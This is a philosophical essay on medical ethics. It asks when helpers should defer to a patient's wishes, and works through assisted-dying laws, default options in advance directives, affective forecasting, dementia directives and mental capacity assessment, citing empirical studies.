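A competent patient in England may refuse life-saving treatment for no reason at all. Laws that allow doctors to help patients die set much stricter conditions. The Netherlands and Oregon both require more than a voluntary request.

Under the Dutch act, in force since 2002, a doctor avoids criminal liability by meeting a set of due-care criteria and reporting the death. He must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, though she need not be dying. He must have informed her about her condition and prospects, and together they must have concluded that she has no reasonable alternative. A second, independent doctor must see her and give a written opinion. The first doctor must then carry out the procedure with due medical care.

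Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which took effect in 1997, allows doctors to prescribe a lethal drug to an adult who asks for it. Two doctors must confirm that she has a terminal disease they expect to kill her within six months, that she is capable of making the decision and that she is acting voluntarily. She need not be suffering. The doctor may not administer the drug, so she has to take it herself.

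A woman whose illness causes unbearable pain but may last thirty years can therefore qualify in the Netherlands but not in Oregon. A woman with five months to live who is not yet in much distress can qualify in Oregon, but would probably not meet the Dutch criteria. The two laws guard against a mistaken request in different ways. A Dutch doctor must judge for himself whether anything else could relieve the suffering, which is partly a judgement about welfare. Under Oregon's time limit, a mistaken request shortens a life by about six months at most, if the prognosis is right. The patient must also take the drug herself, so she can change her mind until the last moment by doing nothing. In both places a doctor may decline to take part.

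*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* considers one way to understand such conditions, which is that people should have whatever powers of consent best serve their interests. Someone who takes this view can hold that being able to authorise our own deaths serves us when we are terminally ill and suffering, but not when we are happy and healthy.

The as-bad-as-death version of the sufficiency claim is awkward to apply here. Only harms count against it, although taken literally it is refuted by every assisted death. A patient for whom more life would be worse than death is not left worse off by dying, and denying her request may bring about an outcome she considers as bad as death. By contrast, consider a healthy man of 20 who asks for a lethal drug the week after his girlfriend leaves him, and who would have been glad to be alive by Christmas. A helper who gave it to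 him would do him about as much harm as one person can do another. Both laws would forbid this, and so would any helper who thought of deference as a duty to respect refusals, since the man has not refused anything.

### When the recipient gives no instruction

If the recipient has neither refused help nor asked for it, the helper has no stated wish to follow. Ruth may have no view about a new drug because she has never heard of it. Her doctor can explain the drug and wait for her to form a view, but how he explains it will affect what she wants.

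Sometimes the helper can't ask what the person wants. In the Burke case, the Disability Rights Commission told the Court of Appeal about Jane Campbell, a high-achieving woman who was severely disabled by spinal muscular atrophy. When she had pneumonia in 2003, two consultants were inclined to conclude that she would not want artificial respiration if she needed it to survive. They changed their minds after her husband showed them a photograph of her taking her degree. They had been trying to work out what she wanted, but had inferred it from their own opinion of how bad her life was. Instructions given in advance can help, but refusals again carry more weight than requests. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors in England and Wales must follow a valid advance refusal, but need only consider an advance request when judging the patient's best interests.

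Other recipients can be asked but hand the decision back to the person helping them. In *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998), the law professor Carl Schneider drew on surveys and patients' memoirs to argue that many patients don't want to make their own medical decisions. In a 1989 survey of 312 patients, Jack Ende and colleagues found that patients strongly wanted information but generally preferred their doctors to decide. For most of them, the wish to decide weakened as the illness described to them became more severe, and older patients wanted less of a say than younger ones. The illnesses were imagined, and real ones may change people's minds in either direction.

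If Ruth says "you decide", a doctor who insists that she choose is going against her wishes. But to follow her wishes, he has to act on his own judgement of her welfare, which deferring to her was supposed to make unnecessary. Caplan, in *Why autonomy needs help*, considers autonomy fundamentally inadequate in healthcare and wants doctors to supplement it with a paternalism based on experience. Ruth can benefit from her doctor's experience without paternalism, because she has asked for it. Whether she comes to harm then depends on how well he chooses, and if Ende's patients are typical, people hand over decisions most readily when the stakes are highest. She can protect herself to some extent by letting him pick the treatment but keeping the right to refuse it.

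## Which of a person's conflicting wishes should a helper follow?

A helper who is willing to do whatever Ruth wants still has to know what she wants. Ruth's physiotherapist has given her balance exercises to do every morning. She tells her doctor that she wants to do them because she is afraid of falling again. But every day for the past fortnight, when her carer has got out the mat, Ruth has said she would rather have her tea. Both wishes concern only her own life, and the carer can't follow both.

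A traditional economist would go by what Ruth does and conclude that she prefers the tea. Her daughter would go by what Ruth tells the doctor, because she thinks her mother is sincere then and merely sleepy at breakfast. Neither can justify the choice as deference to Ruth, since both wishes are hers. Ruth could have settled which wish should win by telling the carer "make me do them, even if I complain", but she has left no such instruction. The carer can ask her for one, though she may answer differently at the doctor's and at breakfast. Until she settles on an answer, the carer can't choose between her wishes just by deferring to her.

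### When the answer depends on the form

People's choices can also conflict with the choices they would have made if someone had put the question differently. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, tested this with seriously ill patients. An advance directive is a document stating what treatment a person wants if she later becomes unable to decide. The 132 participants were outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least 50, had incurable chest diseases and had not yet made a directive. The researchers randomly gave each patient one of three legally valid forms with the same options. On one form, they had already selected comfort care and the refusal of life-sustaining treatments such as feeding tubes. On another, they had selected life-prolonging care and those treatments. The third had nothing selected. Patients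 could override a selection by crossing it out and initialling a different line.

The researchers analysed 94 completed forms. Of the patients whose form already favoured comfort, 77% chose it, compared with 61% of those with the unmarked form and 43% of those whose form favoured prolonging life. In the same order, 54%, 45% and 26% refused a feeding tube. A researcher then telephoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 who had returned a form wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person who would decide on his behalf, and the other never sent in a new form. Two months later, patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning.

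This was a small trial in one health system, and more than a quarter of the participants never returned a form. But a larger trial with 515 patients, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), had a similar result. Among those who returned valid forms, 63.5%, 49.5% and 37.5% in the three groups chose comfort. The effect also appeared among Chinese cancer patients. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 66% of them chose to prolong life when that option was preselected, and about 33% did when comfort was preselected.

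If marking an option on the form only ever draws people towards it, then about 43% of the patients in the smaller trial would have chosen comfort on either marked form, 23% would have chosen it on neither, and the other 34% would have chosen whichever option was marked. A doctor who defers to these patients' choices would therefore be following a choice that depends on the form for about a third of them. Since each patient fills in only one form, the doctor can't tell which patients these are.

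He can't avoid the problem by using the unmarked form, because the researchers had listed comfort first on it, and people tend to pick the first option they see. He can't avoid it by collecting no forms either, because American hospitals generally try to prolong life unless someone asks them not to.

It is harder to say whether the forms harmed anyone. In the larger trial, the marks changed what patients chose, but the researchers found no differences in quality of life, place of death or admissions to intensive care. Perhaps many of the patients never reached the point where the directive mattered, or their doctors paid little attention to it. Where doctors follow a directive closely, an option that someone else marked in advance could determine whether a patient spends her last weeks on a ventilator.

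### Wishes that rest on a forecast

Sometimes a wish conflicts with the aim it is supposed to serve. A man whose kidneys are failing may refuse dialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood, because he wants a happy life and expects to be miserable on the machine. If he is wrong about that, his refusal defeats his purpose. Psychologists call this kind of prediction about one's own feelings "affective forecasting".

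Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared 49 patients who had dialysis three times a week with 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, everyone carried a small computer that beeped at random, about every 90 minutes, and they rated how they had been feeling just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The healthy people also estimated what their mood would be if they had been on dialysis for at least a year. Their estimates averaged −0.38, on the unpleasant side of the scale, although the real patients' average was on the pleasant side.

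The patients also overestimated what they would have averaged if they had never been ill. They put it at 1.16, well above what healthy people reported.

Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, although those who declined gave similar ratings when asked about a typical week. Someone used to illness may also call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call only slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt this, but they can't rule it out. They also point out that people value things other than mood, including achievement and meaning. If the man refuses dialysis because it would end his career as a ship's engineer, these results give him no reason to reconsider.

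People predict their feelings about ordinary life much better. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated their positive feelings by two or three points on average, and their negative feelings by about six points at most. They did worse over a whole week, overestimating negative feelings by about 16 points compared with their ratings at the time. Since people have far more experience of ordinary days than of kidney failure, this pattern supports Mill's view that people's judgement deserves most trust when it rests on experience.

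If the man refuses dialysis, deference requires his doctor not to treat him. The doctor can still tell him how patients on dialysis rated their days and ask him again. (Whether the doctor should go further and follow what the man would want on full reflection is a separate question.) If the man still refuses, the doctor has no second wish to weigh, yet the refusal may leave the man much worse off.

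### Better off by whose judgement?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the use of defaults as public policy in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge, like the marks on the patients' forms, steers people towards one option without removing the others. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". If this standard works, a helper who has to present a choice somehow could pick the presentation whose results the recipient will approve of.

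Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, describes cases where he thinks it works. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is glad to get. Sunstein compares this kind of help to satellite navigation, which improves the route but leaves the destination to the driver. Joan, a student, drinks more than she would like and can't seem to cut down until her university tells students, accurately, that four in five of them drink at most twice a month. She is also glad of the help. Joan's conflict resembles Ruth's over the exercises, and Sunstein favours the wish Joan holds both before and after the nudge. On this standard, Ruth's carer might put out the exercise mat before putting the kettle on, as long as Ruth is pleased afterwards.

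Robert Sugden, an economist who has long criticised nudging, accepts cases like Joan's but doubts that there are very many of them. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70% said they did. In his reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), Sugden objects that this sets the bar very low, and he would rather see how many people use devices that really constrain them. He mentions a British betting firm that gave its 2.7 million online customers a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts for a while. Customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, roughly one in 900.

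The disagreement is deeper when people have no firm view to begin with. One of Sunstein's examples is Mary, who would prefer whichever health insurance plan she found herself enrolled in, cheap or expensive. Another is Thomas, who is unsure about a risky operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. He is content either way. Sunstein admits that his standard doesn't determine which outcome the doctor should choose, though it does rule out anything Thomas would dislike afterwards. He thinks the doctor has to decide by looking directly at Thomas's welfare.

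Sugden thinks Sunstein has conceded too little. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, reads a website that dwells on the risks. He may now wish he had refused. His opinion depends on what he is looking at, both before and after he agrees, so his approval can't settle which presentation was right. The standard would need to rest on a "latent preference" that Thomas would act on if he had all the facts and made no errors. Sugden argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe such a preference exists. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner likes cake and fruit equally and feels like eating whichever is at the front of the display. If the staff swap them, he changes his choice, but he hasn't made a mistake that anyone could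 correct.

Sugden is right that removing every error need not leave a single preference, but some people do have one. On the figures above, two-thirds of the patients in Philadelphia would have made the same choice whichever form they received. Whether someone has a settled preference depends on the person and the decision, and a helper can investigate by asking the question in more than one way. If Thomas wants the operation under both descriptions, deferring to him means operating. If his answer changes with the description, deference could support either choice. If he has no view until the doctor starts talking, deference can't guide the doctor, who would be following a wish that the doctor had just created.

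### Ranking only what people never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for such conflicts that makes no claim about what underlies people's choices. They call an option x unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options are and however the choice is framed. A framing, which they call an "ancillary condition", is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but has no bearing on how good the result is for her, such as the order of the options, a default, or the time at which she chooses.

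Suppose a social worker offers Ruth three places to live: her own home, the care home, and a sheltered flat, which is a private flat with a warden on call. When the social worker talks about the risk of falls, Ruth ranks the flat first, the care home second and her own home last. When the social worker talks about how Ruth would spend her days, Ruth ranks her own home first, the flat second and the care home last.

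| Options available | Talk of falls | Talk of daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Own home, flat | Flat | Own home |
| Own home, care home | Care home | Own home |
| Flat, care home | Flat | Flat |
| All three | Flat | Own home |

Ruth never chooses the care home when she could have the flat, so the rule ranks the flat above the care home. It doesn't rank her own home against either of them, because her choice in each pair depends on how the options are framed. If all three are available, deferring to Ruth under this rule excludes the care home and leaves her own home and the flat. But if someone else takes the flat, Ruth is back to choosing between her own home and the care home, and the rule excludes neither.

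The rule's caution has advantages. It never rules out an option that Ruth would choose from those available, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs. They also prove that the rankings never form a circle, so a helper who follows them can't move Ruth through a series of improvements by this standard and return her to where she started.

The drawback is that each additional framing can remove a ranking but can't add one, because the rule ranks one option above another only when Ruth prefers it under every framing. If a brochure with pictures of the gardens would lead her to choose the care home over the flat, the rule no longer ranks the flat above the care home, which was its only firm ranking.

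Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow whoever applies the rule to leave out choices he has good reason to distrust, such as those people make when someone has confused or manipulated them. If the social worker had exaggerated the danger of falls, the doctor could ignore what Ruth said in that conversation, and her remaining choices would put her own home first. But a doctor who prefers the care home might instead think that the talk of Ruth's garden and old armchair was manipulative. The rule usefully requires him to declare which choices he is ignoring, but his reason for ignoring them must come from outside the rule.

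### Binding a later self

The rule gives no ranking when someone prefers x the day before and y on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel observe that one could argue for the earlier choice because temptation is still far away, or for the later one because she properly appreciates the reward only then. They don't think choices alone can settle which is better.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes such a conflict lasting decades. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think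 of the man who asks her as only a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she may feel as if she has obligations to two different people. Only the young man could release her from the promise, and he is no longer there to do it.

The wife in Parfit's story can't decide simply by deferring to her husband, because his wishes conflict and he was as informed and in his right mind when he extracted the promise as he is now. The promise is a reason to side with the younger man, but it would bind her even if his wishes were a poor guide to his good. Suppose instead that a greedy young nobleman made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and at 45 he has grown generous. Few people would want her to keep that promise. If we side with the younger man in Parfit's story and the older man in this one, we are probably favouring generosity, so our verdicts are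 little help in deciding whether earlier or later wishes should prevail.

Arrangements like the nobleman's are called Ulysses contracts, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens and told them to ignore him if he asked for release. In psychiatry, a woman with bipolar disorder might ask while she is well that her doctors admit her to hospital during her next manic episode, even if by then she insists that she has never felt better. Tania Gergel and colleagues, in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), analysed the answers of 565 people in Britain with the condition and found that 82% endorsed such directives, mostly because they believed that illness distorts their thinking.

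If mania has taken away the woman's capacity to decide, a helper who defers to her competent wishes should admit her. But by then she may already have emptied her bank account, so she may want the contract to apply earlier, while she still has capacity. In that case her earlier and present wishes are both competent, and deferring to competent wishes doesn't settle which one to follow. The argument for following the earlier wish is stronger for her than for the nobleman, because her mania will pass and she will probably be glad of the contract again, while his ideals may never return.

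A helper can't choose between conflicting wishes only by how long they last, though. A patient under local anaesthetic may have wanted his operation for months and might be glad of it for years afterwards, but if he tells the surgeon to stop halfway through, she must normally stop as soon as she safely can. Anyone who thinks the contract should override the woman's objections has to explain why her case is different. The most likely explanation is that her judgement is impaired even though she has capacity, but that is hard to establish from a cheerful mood and a new coat. A contract is safer if it names the signs that should trigger it, and if it expires soon, as the gamblers' lockouts do.

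### Advance refusals and dementia

A woman with bipolar disorder can usually expect to recover and review her contract, but a person with advanced dementia can't. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using a real patient called Margo, who was in her fifties and had Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, reported that she painted the same simple picture again and again and enjoyed mystery novels although she kept losing her place. He thought she seemed one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, with full capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

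Dworkin would withhold the life-saving treatment that Margo refused before she developed dementia. He distinguishes our experiential interests in enjoying what we do from our critical interests in making something of our lives by our own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so only her earlier self could judge what would fit it. He also thinks the right of autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their characters. Margo has lost this ability and can't make a new decision to replace her earlier one, so on his view respecting her autonomy means following the earlier decision.

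Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people sign advance directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise them once they find out. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about whether their lives form a coherent whole, since many take life as it comes. Above all, she thought that a patient with dementia has present interests that her earlier preferences shouldn't override.

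The evidence on forecasting and defaults gives Dresser some support. Healthy people badly misjudged life on dialysis, and they may misjudge dementia as well, although dialysis patients could report their own moods and Margo might not be able to. It is also hard to regard a directive as expressing someone's deepest values if they would have chosen the opposite had the other box already been marked. This objection applies more to a form filled in at a clinic than to a letter that Margo had thought about for months and written herself.

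In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues instead that many patients in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can't survey their lives as a whole but still value things. On her account, valuing something involves more than wanting it. A person who values her painting thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud when it goes well. Such a patient still has critical interests, and helpers can respect her autonomy by helping her act on her present values. So it matters whether Margo merely likes holding the brush or thinks her pictures are worth making.

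If she still values things that only a living person can have, her current wishes conflict with those in the document, and the doctor could defer to either. But suppose she only enjoys herself and has no opinion about antibiotics. Her contentment is strong evidence about her welfare, but it isn't a wish about treatment. The only such wish she ever expressed is in the document, so deferring to her means letting her die. On a hedonist theory of welfare, this could be a grave harm, since it ends a life that she is enjoying. On Dworkin's view, she would be worse off if the doctor saved her. The doctor can't determine from the document which theory is correct.

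The law has had trouble with such cases too. In England and Wales, an advance refusal stops applying if the person has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. Lawyers could disagree about whether cheerful painting counts. In the Netherlands, a woman of 74 with advanced dementia had written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In her nursing home she sometimes asked to die and sometimes said that it wasn't time yet. In 2016 a doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when she stirred, her relatives held her down while the doctor ended her life. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may act on a written request after a patient becomes unable to express her will. The ruling settles which wish a Dutch doctor may follow, but it doesn't show that following it was better for the woman.

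### Experiences that change a person's values

Ruth's granddaughter, Anna, is 30, has no children and has asked her doctor to sterilise her. She has wanted this for years. So far she has no conflicting wish, but if she had a child she might come to value her life quite differently.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't make such decisions in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would value it. People can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, so Anna doesn't know beforehand what she would be accepting or refusing. Parenthood may also change what she cares about. Paul compares the choice to deciding whether to become a vampire when all your friends who have done so say they love being one. They may be telling the truth, but they are judging by vampires' values. Anna could ask parents whether they are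 glad they had children, but their answers would depend partly on values they acquired by becoming parents.

Suppose Anna now values a childless life at 8 and life as a parent at 3, but if she became a parent she would value the childless life at 2 and life as a parent at 9. (These numbers are invented.) Sterilisation then leaves her 5 better off by her present values and 7 worse off by the values she would have as a parent. If the doctor defers to Anna, he will sterilise her, because that is what she wants and the parent who might disagree with her doesn't exist. But whether he harms her by doing so depends on which values we use to measure her welfare.

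Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to combine them in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who have to decide together. The value of each possible life is a weighted average of the values that her different selves within that life would give it. Let w be the weight of Anna's present self, and ignore her past. If she stays childless and her values don't change, all her selves rate that life at 8. If she becomes a parent, her present self rates that life at 3 and her later self at 9, which gives

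3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

The childless life is better if 8 is greater than 9 − 6w, that is, if w is more than 1/6. So even if Anna gives her present values only a fifth of the weight, she should stay childless. This method improves on saying that the two sets of values can't be compared. But it assumes that an 8 means the same for both selves, and somebody has to choose w. Anna would choose it using her present values, and a doctor who chose it for her would no longer simply be deferring to her.

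Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what they would become. Anna can answer that question, and her answer is no. The doctor could offer her a contraceptive implant, which would prevent pregnancy for several years and leave her free to change her mind. But women who ask for sterilisation have often heard this suggestion before, and Anna may fairly reply that she has been free to change her mind for ten years and hasn't.

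## When is someone not in a position to decide?

Mill argues that if a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him "without any real infringement of his liberty", because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, Mill thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so other people should just warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

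In many cases where deferring to someone seems to do harm, the person didn't know something important, gave in to pressure, or couldn't think clearly. Someone who thinks respect for autonomy is enough can reply that helpers should defer only to choices that are informed, voluntary and made with capacity, so these cases don't count against the view. Deferring only to such choices is called soft paternalism, and hospitals practise it every day. The reply works only if helpers can tell which choices qualify without first deciding which choices are harmful. Helpers also need another rule for people whose choices don't qualify.

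### The legal test

So far we have assumed that Ruth has capacity. Suppose a memory clinic has found signs of early dementia, and her doctor wonders whether she can still decide where to live. In England and Wales, he must apply the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. He has to assume that Ruth has capacity unless the evidence shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. Before treating her as unable to decide, he must take all practicable steps to help her do so, and he may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain prevents her from doing one or more of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it in deciding, or communicating her decision.

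To understand the information, Ruth has to grasp the foreseeable consequences of going home, moving to the care home and putting off the decision, but not the statistics on hip fractures. The doctor has to explain things in a way that suits her, with pictures if they help. If she misses half of what he says because she left her hearing aid at home, he can't conclude anything from her answers. She only has to keep the facts in mind while she makes the decision, so she may forget the whole conversation later that day and still meet this requirement.

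Most disagreements are about whether the person can weigh the information. If Ruth says that she may well fall again but would rather risk it than spend her evenings in that lounge, she has weighed the information, even if the doctor disagrees with her choice. If she is lying in hospital with bruised ribs and insists that she has never fallen, she hasn't used it. The case is harder if she agrees that she might fall and explains sensibly that she would press the alarm round her neck, but an occupational therapist takes her home for the afternoon and finds that she hangs the alarm on a hook by the door and forgets about it. Ruth can reason about the danger on the ward but doesn't use what she knows at home, and a doctor who tests her only by talking to her would miss this.

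Communication is unlikely to be a problem for Ruth. For a paralysed patient a blink may be enough, since the Act accepts any means.

The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide by the mental health charity, gives moving into a care home as an example of a complicated decision that someone may be unable to make even if they can make simpler ones. So Ruth could be unable to decide where to live but able to decide when her carer should come. And if a urinary infection has made her delirious, she may be unable to make a decision on Monday that she can make by Friday.

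Ignorance and pressure need different remedies. If Ruth hasn't heard that her neighbour has moved away, someone should tell her. If her daughter has threatened never to visit her again unless she accepts the care home, Ruth may pass all four parts of the test and still not be choosing freely. English judges have kept a separate power to protect capable adults from this kind of pressure.

If Ruth fails the test, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. That person must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, the views of people who care for her, and whether something less restrictive would work as well. Her wish to go home still counts, but it is no longer decisive. Because the test is pass or fail, a small difference in how well she reasons on the day can change who decides where she spends the rest of her life.

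### How many people fail it

Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 58 studies and found that on average 34% of patients in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked capacity to consent to treatment or admission. The difference was not statistically significant. A rule of deferring to patients only when they have capacity therefore gives no guidance for about a third of those on an ordinary ward, where the grave decisions that tempt helpers to override people often arise.

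Results vary a lot around these averages. Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, found that most psychiatric inpatients could make treatment decisions, but that the proportion depended on the decision, the stage of the admission and the method of assessment. In a sample of 215 inpatients, researchers who used a strict cut-off on a standard questionnaire classed four (1.86%) as wholly incapable. When they applied the criteria in Irish law, the figure was 75 (34.9%). Assessors who use the same method do tend to agree with one another, but their agreement doesn't establish where the threshold for capacity should be.

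Doctors also overlook many patients who would fail a capacity test. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a 2026 paper on training young doctors, cites findings that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and that clinicians recognised this in only 42% of them. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of patients newly admitted to a general medical ward, 52 patients (26.7%) lacked capacity. This was obvious in 38 of them, such as those who were unconscious, but only a psychiatrist's examination identified the other 14. A confused patient who politely agrees to everything gives her doctor little reason to test her. So a helper who intends to defer only to people with capacity will unknowingly defer to many who lack it.

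### What patients think afterwards

If a helper overrides someone who can't decide, that person may later recover and say whether the helper was right. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this the "thank you" theory of paternalistic intervention. *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009) tested it at the Maudsley Hospital in London. The researchers interviewed 200 newly admitted patients and judged that 115 lacked capacity to make the main decision about their treatment, which was usually whether to take medication or stay in hospital. After about a month, or on discharge if that came sooner, they managed to interview 94 of the 115 again. They first reassessed each patient's capacity and then asked, "do you think the right decisions were taken on your behalf?"

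Of the 35 patients who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) approved of doctors having decided for them. Approval was about as common among legally detained patients as among those admitted without legal powers. Of the 21 detained patients who regained capacity, 19 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it, though four wished some of the doctors' decisions had gone differently.

The 83% comes from a small sample in one deprived part of a city, and the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 93%. Some patients may have given the answer they thought would get them home sooner, although the researchers told them that their answers wouldn't affect their care. More importantly, the patients who regained capacity within a month may be those whom treatment helped most. Another 59 hadn't regained it, and only 20 of the 49 who could answer approved. Across both groups, 49 of 84 patients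 approved, or 58%. Discounting the views of patients who still lacked capacity would leave no verdict from most of the people whom the doctors treated.

Larger studies have found less approval. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covered ten European countries, found that 62.6% of 1,353 patients approved of their admission three months later. Among those who had been forcibly medicated, 57.7% approved. Owen and colleagues also mention a British study in which only 40% of patients thought, a year later, that their involuntary admission was justified, but nobody had tested whether these patients had capacity when they answered.

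The studies give soft paternalists some support. Most people who quickly recover their capacity think someone else needed to decide for them while they were ill. But about one in six in the Maudsley study did not agree, and a doctor can't tell on the day of admission which patients these will be.

### Should riskier choices require more capacity?

Ruth's doctor might reasonably test her capacity more carefully if she refused a life-saving operation than if she asked for a different breakfast. In the mid-1980s the ethicist James Drane proposed three standards for a patient's capacity to decide. To accept a safe and effective treatment, a patient need only be aware of her situation and agree to be treated. If the treatment has serious drawbacks or uncertain benefits, she must understand the options. If her choice is very dangerous and both doctors and the public would find it irrational, she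 must fully appreciate what she is doing and give reasons based on her own beliefs. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar sliding scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They thought the standard should rise with the harm a patient risks, because it has to balance her welfare against her interest in deciding for herself.

Many lawyers accept some version of the idea that how much capacity a patient needs depends on the stakes. The literature review *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* finds some consistency between legal systems in requiring more of patients when an intervention is more severe and its effects last longer. In 1992 the English judge Lord Donaldson held that a patient needs greater capacity for a graver decision.

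On this scale, if surgery will probably save Ruth's life, she needs little capacity to accept it but a great deal to refuse it. She could therefore be capable of saying yes but not of saying no, with the same understanding and reasoning ability. Buchanan and Brock accept this odd result. Critics reply that if Ruth understands the operation well enough to agree to it, she understands it well enough to decline. They suspect that the doctor is judging her answer and calling it a judgement of her abilities.

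One way to avoid the odd result is to leave the required ability fixed and ask for better evidence of it when more is at stake, as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress suggest in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Let p be the probability that Ruth lacks capacity. Let c be the net cost of overriding her if she has it, and d the net cost of following her wishes if she hasn't. Overriding her does less expected harm when

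pd > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(c + d).

If following an incapable patient's refusal is as bad as overriding a capable patient's, the doctor should override Ruth only when he thinks it more likely than not that she lacks capacity. This matches the balance of probabilities in the Mental Capacity Act. But if wrongly following a refusal is nine times as bad as wrongly overriding one, the threshold falls to 1/10. He should then override Ruth even if he is 89% sure that she has capacity, and in a large group of such patients he would override about eight capable people for each incapable one. English law rules this out because its standard of proof stays at one half.

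The formula also confirms the critics' suspicion that Ruth's welfare affects whether she may decide, because nobody can work out d without judging how bad the refusal would be for her. A defender of the scale can reply that welfare determines only how careful the doctor should be. Once Ruth passes a demanding test, he has to let her refuse the operation, whereas a hard paternalist might still stop her. That difference disappears if the standard becomes so demanding that nobody who refuses could meet it.

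### Clear reasoning from altered values

Anorexia nervosa is an illness in which people severely restrict what they eat, usually because they dread gaining weight. Some die of it. The legal test is hard to apply here because patients who refuse treatment often seem to understand everything.

For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They gave the patients a standard structured test of understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice. The patients typically met its criteria easily, according to *Appreciating anorexia* (2006), a commentary by Grisso and Appelbaum, two of the test's designers. They understood what anorexia was and what it might do to them, and they didn't usually deny having it. But the interviews revealed some difficulties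 in their thinking and changes in what they valued. Tan and colleagues suggested that "pathological values", values that come from the illness, might affect capacity in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

Suppose Beth, a 19-year-old student, knows that her anorexia may kill her and says she would rather risk death than gain weight. Her conclusion follows from how much she cares about being thin. Two years ago she would have thought it absurd, and if she recovers she may think so again. A doctor who defers to her is following a wish that the illness may have produced, and she could die as a result.

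Doctors can't distrust Beth's values just because they are new and dangerous. Someone who converts to a religion that forbids blood transfusions also acquires values that may kill him, and doctors must let him refuse blood. The difference has to be that Beth's values come from an illness. This may be clear if she fell ill last year. If she has had anorexia since she was 12, she has no earlier adult values for comparison, and a doctor may have little evidence that a particular value is pathological except that it leads her to starve. The philosopher Demian Whiting criticised the whole concept of pathological values. In *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept* (2009), Tan, Stewart and Hope replied that they had suggested the concept might be relevant, and that their main aim was to give the debate an empirical basis.

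*The ability to value*, a 2024 paper on capacity, objects that a doctor who finds patients incapable because of what they value is deciding which values are correct. It proposes assessing instead whether patients can value things properly. It also notes that many patients with anorexia have conflicting values. They may care enormously about being thin and also want not to die.

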